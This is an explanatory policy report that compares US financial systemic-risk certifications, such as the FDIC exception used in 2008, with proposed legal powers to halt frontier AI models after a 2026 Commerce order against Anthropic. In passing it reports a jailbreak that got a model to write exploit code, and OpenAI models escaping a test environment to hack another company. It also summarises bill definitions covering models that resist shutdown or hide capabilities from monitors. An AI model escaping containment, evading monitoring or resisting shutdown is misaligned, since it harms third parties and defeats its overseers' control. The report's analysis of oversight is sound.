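# Financial systemic-risk determinations as a model for certifying AI emergencies

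## Why governments certify emergencies, and the bodies that do it in US finance

In United States financial law, a certification is a formal finding by named officials that an emergency exists, which gives them powers they do not otherwise have. Congress has created several such powers. One lets the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures bank deposits, protect every depositor of a failed bank when the ordinary rules would leave some of them with losses. Another lets the Federal Reserve, the central bank, make emergency loans to borrowers beyond its usual ones. A third, created in 2010, lets the government put a failing financial company under FDIC control instead of sending it to bankruptcy court. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, officials invoked the power to protect all depositors within a single weekend.

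These powers exist because financial firms can fail very fast and bring down others when they do. A bank run is the simplest example.

### How a bank run works

A bank takes deposits that customers may withdraw at any time and lends most of the money out for years. It cannot get that money back early without a loss. On most days this does not matter, because few customers want their cash. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) gives a small numerical version of the model of bank runs that Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983.

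Suppose 100 people each deposit $1 in a bank. The bank buys assets that will be worth $200 if it holds them to the end but only $100 if it sells them early. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If only those 25 do so, it sells $32 of assets to pay them, the other $68 doubles to $136, and the 75 who waited get about $1.81 each. The bank is sound in that it can keep all its promises as long as people withdraw only when they need to.

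Now suppose half the depositors come on the same day. The bank has to sell $64 of assets. The remaining $36 grows to $72, and the 50 people who stayed get $1.44 each, less than they expected but still more than they would have got by leaving. A few more withdrawals reverse that, as Diamond's formula shows when worked through for larger numbers:

| Depositors who withdraw early | Assets the bank must sell | Left for each depositor who waits |
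| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | $32.00 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $64.00 | $1.44 |
| 57 | $72.96 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $89.60 | $0.69 |
| 79 | all $100, and still short | nothing |

If more than 56.25 percent of depositors withdraw early, waiting pays less than $1.28, so even a depositor who doesn't need the money does better to withdraw. Each depositor's choice therefore depends on what they expect the others to do, and those expectations can be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects only the 25 to withdraw, only they do, but if everyone expects a run, everyone runs and the bank fails, even though its assets haven't changed. A shift from calm to panic requires something that nearly all depositors see and believe the others see. Diamond points out that a newspaper story can be enough, even one that many readers know is wrong, because they may expect the rest to act on it.

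Real runs are rarely pure panic. The two banks that failed in March 2023 had large unrealized losses on their bonds, according to the FDIC's *Options for Deposit Insurance Reform* (2023), so their depositors' fears had some basis. During a run, officials may have to act before they know how much of the trouble comes from panic and how much from bad assets.

### Insurance, receivership and contagion

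The United States responded to bank runs with two institutions. Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, partly to give banks short of cash a lender of last resort, according to the Richmond Fed, one of its regional banks. Deposit insurance followed in 1933, after more than 9,000 financial institutions had suspended operations in four years. Insured depositors get their money back whatever other depositors do, so they have no reason to guess whether others will run.

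But the insurance covers only up to $250,000 per depositor, per bank, for each category of account ownership. The FDIC found that more than 99 percent of accounts were under that limit in December 2022, yet uninsured deposits, the amounts above it, had peaked in 2021 at 46.6 percent of all deposits, the highest share since 1949. A small number of large accounts, including business payroll accounts, hold much of the money, and their owners still have a reason to join a run.

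When a bank fails, the state or federal authority that chartered it closes it, and the FDIC normally becomes its receiver. The receiver takes over the bank's premises, records and assets, sells what it can (often to a healthy bank) and pays the creditors. The FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook* gives the order of payment: the receiver's own costs and any secured claims, then depositors, then general creditors, and finally shareholders. Failed banks do not go through bankruptcy, where a court would decide which claims to allow. No court supervises the receiver, and judges can review its decisions only in limited circumstances.

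In an invented example, a failed bank has $60 million of insured deposits and $40 million of uninsured ones, and the receiver recovers $80 million for depositors. The FDIC pays the insured depositors in full and takes over their claim on the bank. It then shares the $80 million with the uninsured depositors in proportion to what each is owed. The FDIC gets back $48 million and loses $12 million, while the uninsured depositors get $32 million and lose $8 million. If the FDIC also covered the uninsured depositors' loss, its own loss would rise to $20 million. The least-cost rule, which Congress enacted in 1991, requires the FDIC to resolve a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, so it may not cover that loss unless a buyer offers enough for the whole bank to make up the difference.

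That calculation covers only the failed bank. Large depositors at similar banks who see the $8 million loss may withdraw their own money. Economists call this contagion, and it is one source of systemic risk, the danger that one firm's failure spreads and damages the whole financial system and the economy.

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2023) lists other ways financial trouble can spread, drawing on the work of Daniel Tarullo, a former governor of the Federal Reserve. A failing firm can impose crippling losses on the firms it owes money to, which may then fail too. Forced sales of assets can push down prices, hurting others who hold the same assets and perhaps forcing them to sell as well. Infrastructure that a market depends on can also break down, stopping trading in that market.

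*Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which the IMF, BIS and FSB wrote for the G20 governments, defines systemic risk as the risk of an interruption of financial services that could seriously harm the wider economy. A fall in share prices would qualify if it stopped banks from lending, but not if it only made people poorer. The guidance also holds that a firm's importance depends on economic conditions. In a weak economy, the failure of a fairly minor firm can set off a general loss of confidence that it would not have caused in a good year. A list of dangerous firms drawn up in advance is therefore not enough, and somebody has to judge the danger when trouble comes.

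### Who makes the judgment

Five federal bodies take part in certifying financial emergencies in the US, including the FDIC, the Federal Reserve Board and the Treasury. The FDIC insures deposits, supervises some banks directly and acts as receiver for failed banks. The Federal Reserve Board heads the central bank, supervises the companies that own banks, and decides on emergency lending. The Treasury is the government's finance department. Its Secretary, a member of the President's cabinet, makes the final finding that lets the FDIC depart from the least-cost rule.

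The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created in 2010, brings together the heads of the federal financial regulators under the Treasury Secretary to look for threats that no single agency would see. The council is not a regulator itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), its main power is designation, a finding that places a financial firm other than a bank under Federal Reserve supervision. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), an independent, non-partisan agency that works for Congress, afterwards examines how the government has spent public money.

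Congress has made the financial regulators, to varying degrees, more independent of the President than ordinary departments are, by means such as fixed terms of office and funding outside the annual budget.

### What a certification consists of

Congress writes an emergency power of this type before anyone needs it. The statute names the officials who must agree, specifies what they must find, and attaches duties to the finding. The systemic risk exception, the 1991 provision that lets the FDIC depart from the least-cost rule, has all three parts, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) explains.

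The Treasury Secretary makes the systemic-risk finding after consulting the President, and only on the written recommendation of two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board. The Secretary must find that the cheapest resolution "would have serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability" and that the FDIC's action would avoid or reduce them. The Secretary must also document the decision and notify the responsible committees of Congress within three days. The FDIC must recover any loss through a charge on banks. GAO must review the episode, and, under a recent amendment, the failed bank's regulator must report to Congress on how it had supervised the bank. Since 2010, the FDIC may use this power only for a bank already in receivership.

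A government without such a statute could pass one when the crisis arrives, but getting a majority in both chambers takes time. In September 2008, in the middle of a panic, the House of Representatives voted down the Treasury's $700 billion rescue plan, then accepted a revised one four days later. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) describes a prominent group of scholars, most notably Roberta Romano, who hold that voters' outrage during a crisis pushes lawmakers into passing hasty, ill-conceived statutes. This is a reason to write emergency powers early, but a weaker one than it first seems, because Congress usually writes them in the aftermath of the previous crisis. The least-cost rule and its exception followed the bank failures of the 1980s, and the powers of 2010 followed the crash of 2008.

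Officials could also act first and find the legal authority later. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks by proclamation, relying on a wartime trading law that may not have applied, and Congress ratified the closure three days later. Some legal theorists defend this pattern, in which officials go beyond the law in an emergency and then answer for it. It is quick, but nobody has settled beforehand what the officials must answer for. There is no stated finding that a court or an auditor could test, no deadline for telling the legislature and no limit on the measures taken. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, nine in ten countries have constitutions that specify the conditions for an emergency, the officials who may declare it and the powers that follow. The US Constitution does not, so the country relies largely on statutes.

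### False alarms and late ones

Officials may certify an emergency that does not exist, or they may miss a real one or recognize it too late. During the 1980s, US regulators often let troubled banks stay open, and in many cases the losses had grown by the time the banks closed. This was late closure rather than late certification, since the systemic-risk exception did not yet exist, but the harm from waiting is similar. The Congressional Research Service raises the possibility that regulators had "itchy trigger fingers" in March 2023, because two mid-sized banks posed little risk to the system in isolation and other banks might have withstood the withdrawals on their own.

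Once officials intervene in a possible crisis, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so it is hard to tell whether they averted a crisis or none was coming. A missed emergency is easier to recognize because the damage is visible. Officials who worry about blame therefore have some reason to risk a false alarm rather than miss an emergency.

The official would be right up to a point. If intervening costs C and would prevent a crisis that does harm H, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of the crisis is greater than C/H. Financial crises can cost far more than resolving the banks involved, and if H is fifty times C, the threshold is 2 percent. Officials who acted at exactly that threshold would be following the right policy even though 49 out of 50 alarms would be false. However, the formula overstates the case for intervention, because the measures may not work and C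 includes more than the money spent. People who expect protection also take more risk (moral hazard), and this effect can build up with each rescue.

An extra sign-off or a stricter demand for evidence makes a false alarm less likely and a delay more likely. Precise triggers restrain officials, but the IMF, BIS and FSB warned that bright lines between systemic and non-systemic firms could cause authorities to overlook real threats. Lawyers also disagree about how far courts should restrain regulators. Samer Saffarini has argued that tougher judicial review would discourage regulators from raising false alarms. Menon replies in *Clarity Before Crisis* (2026) that Saffarini expects too much of judges and that Congress should instead define the triggers and limit the tools in advance. Relying on a judicial veto alone, Menon writes, risks "not modesty, but paralysis." A definition written in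 advance can still be too narrow for the next crisis, but it would let Congress choose the balance between false alarms and delay openly, before anyone is under pressure.

### Why the model interests people concerned with AI

A government that learns of a serious danger from an AI model may also have only hours to decide what to do. The frontier developer, the company that trained the model, would hold most of the evidence, much as a bank holds most of the evidence about its own finances. A stop order, by which a government restricts or shuts down a model or its training, could cut off a service that many people and businesses depend on. Financial certifications are a working example of how to give officials powers this disruptive quickly while fixing in advance who must agree, what they must find and whom they must tell. The comparison has limits, since a guarantee can end a bank run if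 depositors merely believe it, whereas a dangerous model remains dangerous until someone restricts it. The US government first faced a real case of this kind in June 2026, when it issued an order against the AI company Anthropic.

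## How the US government can halt an AI model today, and the bills that would change it

Congress has never passed a law for halting an AI model. When the Commerce Department decided to stop one in June 2026, it used export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. The order lasted 18 days. Within six weeks of the order, members of Congress had introduced two bills that would give officials a power designed for halting AI models.

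### The order of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, for defending software against attack. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

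Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, in the United States or abroad. Anyone who disobeyed faced "prompt criminal and civil penalties," according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

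The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg printed the letter's text on June 16. In it, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but he did not say for what purpose or what evidence he had.

Outsiders know about the evidence only from other accounts. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the administration's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw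 the model, that the company had refused, and that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon."

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), posted the same day, the company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that the technique turned up minor flaws experts already knew about. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic later reran the exploit demonstration on other models, and every one it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code. If that is right, Fable 5 added little to what attackers already had. But these are the company's own tests, and the government published no evaluation to compare them with.

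Lutnick withdrew the restrictions in two steps. His June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time," and Fable 5 remained unavailable. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that his June 30 letter ended the license requirement for both models. Access returned worldwide the next day.

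By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique. The company says the classifier works in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Lutnick's public explanation, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune, was that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. No rule had set out in advance what would end the restriction, so another developer could not learn from the episode what it would have to do.

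The shutdown also hurt people who were using the models for defense. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift it. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) points out that foreign governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight."

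### Was it lawful, and who could check?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it before. The other is a regulation that lets the department inform a single company that it needs a license because of an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had sent them before, mostly to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

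The order did not fit these grounds well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, stay on Anthropic's computers. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought the department lacked that power.

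Rozenshtein nonetheless calls the legal framework plausible on its face. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of the model's answers might qualify if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and named no controlled item that their answers would help to build. The essay's objection looks stronger than Rozenshtein's defense for ordinary users, who have no access to the weights.

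Nobody outside the Commerce Department had to agree to the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had neither undergone nor needed interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. The systemic risk exception, by contrast, requires the agreement of the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury.

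Four House members had already sent Lutnick questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and the test reports behind it. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, what criteria would govern lifting the order, and whether the department had skipped an interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control. Three of the four, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, put their names to bills the following month.

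Anthropic could have applied for a license or gone to court, but it chose to negotiate. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on June 23, asking a federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later.

The department has not given up the power it asserted. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers may show the government a model up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released its newest models to a small group of approved partners first. Developers have good reason to treat such a request as an instruction, because they might lose their product within 90 minutes.

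### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July, OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Days later, on July 23, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House as H.R. 9917.

The bill would first make sure that a shutdown is technically possible. It covers commercial AI systems built with more than $100 million of computing power, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down completely.

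The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order any of those steps after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down, and a model hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system. They also include unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage, and loss of control, which the bill defines as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Incidents during structured testing do not count, so it is debatable whether the bill would cover a case like OpenAI's, where the models escaped from a test.

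Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The company must carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, and warn the users the order will affect. Officials then verify compliance by audit or inspection. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary has five days to answer. The order stays in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary does not answer in time, the request counts as refused. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

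The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and no expiry date for the order. The government would have had difficulty using this bill to shut down a model on the evidence from June. A person had tricked Fable 5 into helping, nobody reported any harm, and the model had not escaped its developer's control. The bill's examples of lost control include a model behaving contrary to its developer's instructions in a high-stakes setting, and the government could perhaps have argued that a jailbroken model does this.

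### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a broader bill on the same day. It would set up federal oversight of frontier developers, with published safety plans, audits and incident reports, and would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how that power would work.

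Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the bill lets officials act before an incident occurs, if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk." It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving help, not otherwise publicly available, with a cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

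After a preliminary determination, the Secretary could issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could extend it only by making a new finding. The Secretary would have to state each order's basis and the conditions for lifting it, and lift it once the developer had met those conditions or the risk had passed.

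A developer could demand an expedited hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington. Anthropic's tests would have been central evidence at such a hearing in June. If Claude Haiku could write the same exploit code, it would be hard to show that Fable 5 gave attackers help they could not get elsewhere. The Secretary would also have had to argue that a few software flaws could cause a billion dollars of damage. However, the whole June episode would have fit within the 45 days of one provisional order.

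Some of the evidence would come from private inspectors. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organization and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. An inspector that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The emergency power would cover every developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the inspection and referral requirements would cover only those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years.

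The bill would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A later Secretary might still be able to send a letter like Lutnick's. Lutnick relied on the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and the Secretary could argue that this is a separate ground.

### Proposals from outside Congress

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint published in August by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would involve the courts much earlier. Senior officials in offices named by statute could halt a model's development or use, order specific fixes, or recall it. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request,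 but only for a fixed period. The government would have to show substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. On that timetable, Lutnick's order would have expired on Monday, June 15, at 5:21 p.m. unless Commerce had asked a court to extend it by then.

Two days before he received the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for the government to have this type of power. He wanted officials to be able to block the release of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism. In November 2026, five months after the order, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed that the government also be able to block risky training. His plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes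 a general pause.

The two bills and the ARI blueprint compare as follows:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | ARI blueprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Present or imminent severe harm |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Senior officials in offices the law would name |
| Consultation | Commerce Secretary and Director of National Intelligence | None in the sponsors' summary | Technical advisers |
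| Permitted actions | Stop the model, cut off users, shut it down | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Halt development or use, order fixes, recall |
| When an order lapses | No fixed date | 45 days if provisional, 90 if final | 72 hours, unless the government seeks an extension in court |
| Appeal | Secretary reconsiders; appeals court reviews | Expedited hearing, then district and appeals courts | Court rules on the extension; ordinary appeals follow |
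| Reporting | Report to Congress on each order; companies report incidents within 15 days | Each order goes to Congress, with reports twice a year; developers report serious incidents | Developers report incidents promptly; GAO reviews the system before it expires after nine years |
| Highest penalty | $20 million a day for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day; criminal if willful | Amount left open |
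| Status | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Introduced July 23, 2026; referred to two House committees | Policy proposal, August 2026 |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists that bill as H.R. 9925, pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027.

### The dispute over shutdown powers

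Many critics of the June order feared that officials would use such a power to reward friends and punish enemies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the order an escalation in "the politicization of AI" and in central control over computing. He had some grounds for this, since the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the new restrictions. Rozenshtein also cited reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

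Lieu said in his statement announcing the bill that the government needs "clear authority and process," according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*. The bills would make arbitrary orders harder, because an official would have to make a defined finding and defend it in court. But both leave the decision to one member of the President's cabinet. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would have to consult others but could still act without their agreement, and neither bill requires the agreement of a body with any independence from the White House.

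Kessler sees less need for legislation. When Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security." A private letter is quicker than a new rule and can address a danger that no rule anticipated. Rep. Jay Obernolte argues, according to his office, that Congress can keep pace with the technology "without undermining American innovation" by concentrating on the largest developers and most advanced models. Those developers could find even a demanding statute easier to plan around than a letter that arrives without warning.

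A shutdown can also cause harm, as the cybersecurity experts complained in June. The Kill Switch Act directs the Secretary, when writing the general rules, to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and the option of letting users fall back on an earlier version of a model. The clause on emergency orders requires action in proportion to the incident but does not mention harm from the shutdown itself.

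Other critics accept the power but doubt how the bill would administer it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes how little the bill does to set up the office of the new Commerce official who would receive incident reports and license the private inspectors. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) welcomed the bill with reservations. ARI's own blueprint differs from the bill on two major points. It would have government examiners do the inspecting until a market of qualified private firms exists, and it would let states set stricter rules, whereas the FRONTIER Act would stop them from adding their own requirements on audits, transparency and incident reporting.

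Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who backs the FRONTIER Act, wants to add rules on containment, meaning measures that keep a model inside its test environment. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he called for a committee vote in September with the Hugging Face attack in mind. An order to a developer can shut down only the copies that the developer controls. If a model had copied itself to someone else's computers, or its weights were already public, officials would need to find the other copies and act against whoever was running them.

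## The FDIC systemic risk exception, 1991 to 2009

Neither of the AI bills is law, so nobody has yet used their powers. The FDIC's systemic risk exception has been law since 1991, and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson invoked it three times in under four months during the financial crisis. Congress wrote the exception to replace a looser test that the FDIC had applied on its own.

### The test before 1991

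Before 1991 the FDIC could generally spend no more to keep a bank open than liquidating it would cost. The limit did not apply if the FDIC found that the bank's continued operation was "essential to provide adequate banking services in the community." GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2010), which reviews how officials used the systemic risk exception in 2008 and 2009, quotes the old wording. The test concerned local customers rather than the financial system, and no other agency had to agree.

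More than 2,000 banks and savings institutions failed in the 1980s. In 1984 the FDIC protected every depositor of Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, at a cost of $1 billion. Andrew Olmem, a former Republican chief counsel of the Senate Banking Committee, writes in The Banking Law Journal (2023) that the committee saw the rescue as a prime example of "too big to fail," the policy of not letting certain large banks collapse. The committee also objected to the FDIC's custom of protecting uninsured depositors at small and medium-sized banks, even when a failure threatened nobody else. It believed that this custom had created significant moral hazard, since large depositors had little reason to care how their bank was run.

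The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 (FDICIA) removed most of this discretion by imposing the least-cost rule. According to govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, the FDIC must compare the present-value costs of all possible methods, document its assumptions about matters such as interest rates and asset sale prices, and keep the records for at least five years. It also may not protect uninsured depositors or other creditors if that would increase its fund's losses. No other statute permits the FDIC to break the rule unless it refers to the rule directly.

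The senators kept one exception, for a failure that "poses a genuine risk to the financial system." Several witnesses had recommended it, including Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve. According to Olmem, Congress required several regulators to sign off so that the exception would not become routine. It went unused for almost 17 years. The rule had real effects in that time, since uninsured depositors lost money in 43 percent of the bank failures between 1992 and 2007. But no crisis on the scale of 2008 tested the exception during those years, so its long disuse is weak evidence of how well the sign-offs restrained anyone.

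### The exception, step by step

The exception is in section 1823(c)(4)(G) of Title 12 of the United States Code. Each board's recommendation needs the votes of "not less than two-thirds of the members." With every seat filled, that means four of the FDIC's five directors and five of the Federal Reserve's seven governors, so two directors or three governors can block a certification. The recommendations also give the Secretary two accounts of the danger, one from the agency whose fund is at risk and one from the agency that monitors the wider markets and payment systems.

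The Treasury Secretary must find that the cheapest way to resolve a bank would have "serious adverse effects" and that the FDIC's help would "avoid or mitigate" them. The first part requires comparing two ways of handling the same bank. A bank does not meet it through size alone, or if its failure would do just as much harm with FDIC help. The second part rules out a rescue with no prospect of working. But "mitigate" is easy to satisfy, and Congress set no figure for "serious" and no standard of proof. Once the Secretary has made the finding, the FDIC may act only "as necessary" to prevent or reduce the harm.

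The Secretary must consult the President but does not need the President's approval. The President can dismiss a Secretary who ignores an objection. In practice, the consultation makes it hard for a President to deny responsibility for the decision later.

After the finding, the Secretary must keep the records for GAO, and the notice to Congress must include "a description of the basis." The three-day deadline for that notice did not yet exist in 2008. GAO must report on the basis for the finding, the purpose of the FDIC's action, and its likely effect on the behavior of banks and uninsured depositors. GAO had no deadline either, and its review came out in April 2010, more than 18 months after Paulson's first finding.

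Congress tightened the reviews in July 2026 through the *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act*. GAO must report within 60 days of a finding and again 180 days later, and must also examine mismanagement at the bank, its pay practices and any failures of supervision. The bank's own regulator must report within 90 days and again 210 days later, though it can give itself 60 more days in some circumstances. Its report must include its examination reports on the bank from the last three years. Congress therefore gets an early account while people still remember the events, and a fuller one once investigators have had time to work.

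Finally, the charge on banks, called a special assessment, keeps the cost off taxpayers.

### Five announcements and three findings

During the crisis the agencies announced five rescues that needed the exception, and the boards recommended all five. Paulson made the required finding for three. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless counts all five as uses of the exception.

| | Announced | Treasury finding | What the FDIC offered | Outcome |
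| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wachovia | September 29, 2008 | September 29, 2008 | To cover losses above $42 billion on $312 billion of loans | Never took effect |
| Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program | October 14, 2008 | October 14, 2008 | To guarantee new bank debt and certain uninsured deposits | More than $600 billion of debt issued; fees exceeded losses overall |
| Citigroup | November 23, 2008 | January 15, 2009 | To share losses above $39.5 billion on about $300 billion of assets | No payout; ended December 2009 |
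| Bank of America | January 16, 2009 | None | To share losses on $118 billion of assets | Abandoned; the bank paid $425 million |
| Legacy Loans Program | March 23, 2009 | None | To guarantee the financing of investors who bought banks' bad loans | Never got beyond a pilot |

According to the regulators, senior officials generally settled each case over a few days, by email, memo, telephone and emergency meeting.

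Wachovia, the country's fourth-largest banking company, had lost more than $9 billion in the first half of 2008, partly on mortgages. In the week before the finding, its share price collapsed and the cost of insuring its debt against default rose sharply. The FDIC analyzed Wachovia's cash and projected that withdrawals would soon leave the bank unable to pay what it owed. On Sunday, September 28, Citigroup and Wells Fargo both bid for Wachovia's banking business with FDIC help. The FDIC chose Citigroup, and Paulson signed the finding on Monday. Citigroup was to bear the first $42 billion of losses on the loans and the FDIC the rest, in theory as much as $270 billion. In return, the FDIC would get $12 billion of preferred stock and warrants.

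The FDIC and the Federal Reserve had projected that the cheapest resolution would cost the insurance fund nothing, but they feared the effects of leaving Wachovia's bondholders and foreign depositors to absorb the losses. Washington Mutual, a large savings institution, had just failed, and its bondholders had lost heavily. Similar losses at Wachovia could have led lenders and foreign depositors to pull their money out of other American banks. Mutual funds were prominent on the Federal Reserve's list of the firms most exposed to Wachovia, and 25 managers of money market funds had already had to step in to protect their investors after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that month.

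A few days later Wachovia agreed to merge with Wells Fargo instead, with no FDIC help. This private deal doesn't prove that the alarm was false, because Wells Fargo had asked for help on the Sunday and Wachovia had to survive until Wells Fargo changed its mind. Treasury and FDIC officials told GAO that one sign of success was that Wachovia opened on Monday and met its obligations. GAO concluded that nobody can know how much damage a failure would have done.

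**The Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program** followed two weeks later and covered the whole industry. The main evidence was the gap between the interest rate banks charged each other for three-month loans and the rate the US government paid to borrow for the same period. This gap is normally small. It was about a third of a percentage point at the start of 2006 and peaked at more than four points in October 2008, which suggested that banks no longer trusted one another to repay. Several other countries had announced guarantees for their own banks, and the Treasury worried that money would move there. The evidence on deposits was much weaker. The FDIC feared large withdrawals of uninsured money but was not tracking them, and it relied on anecdotal reports from banks and their supervisors.

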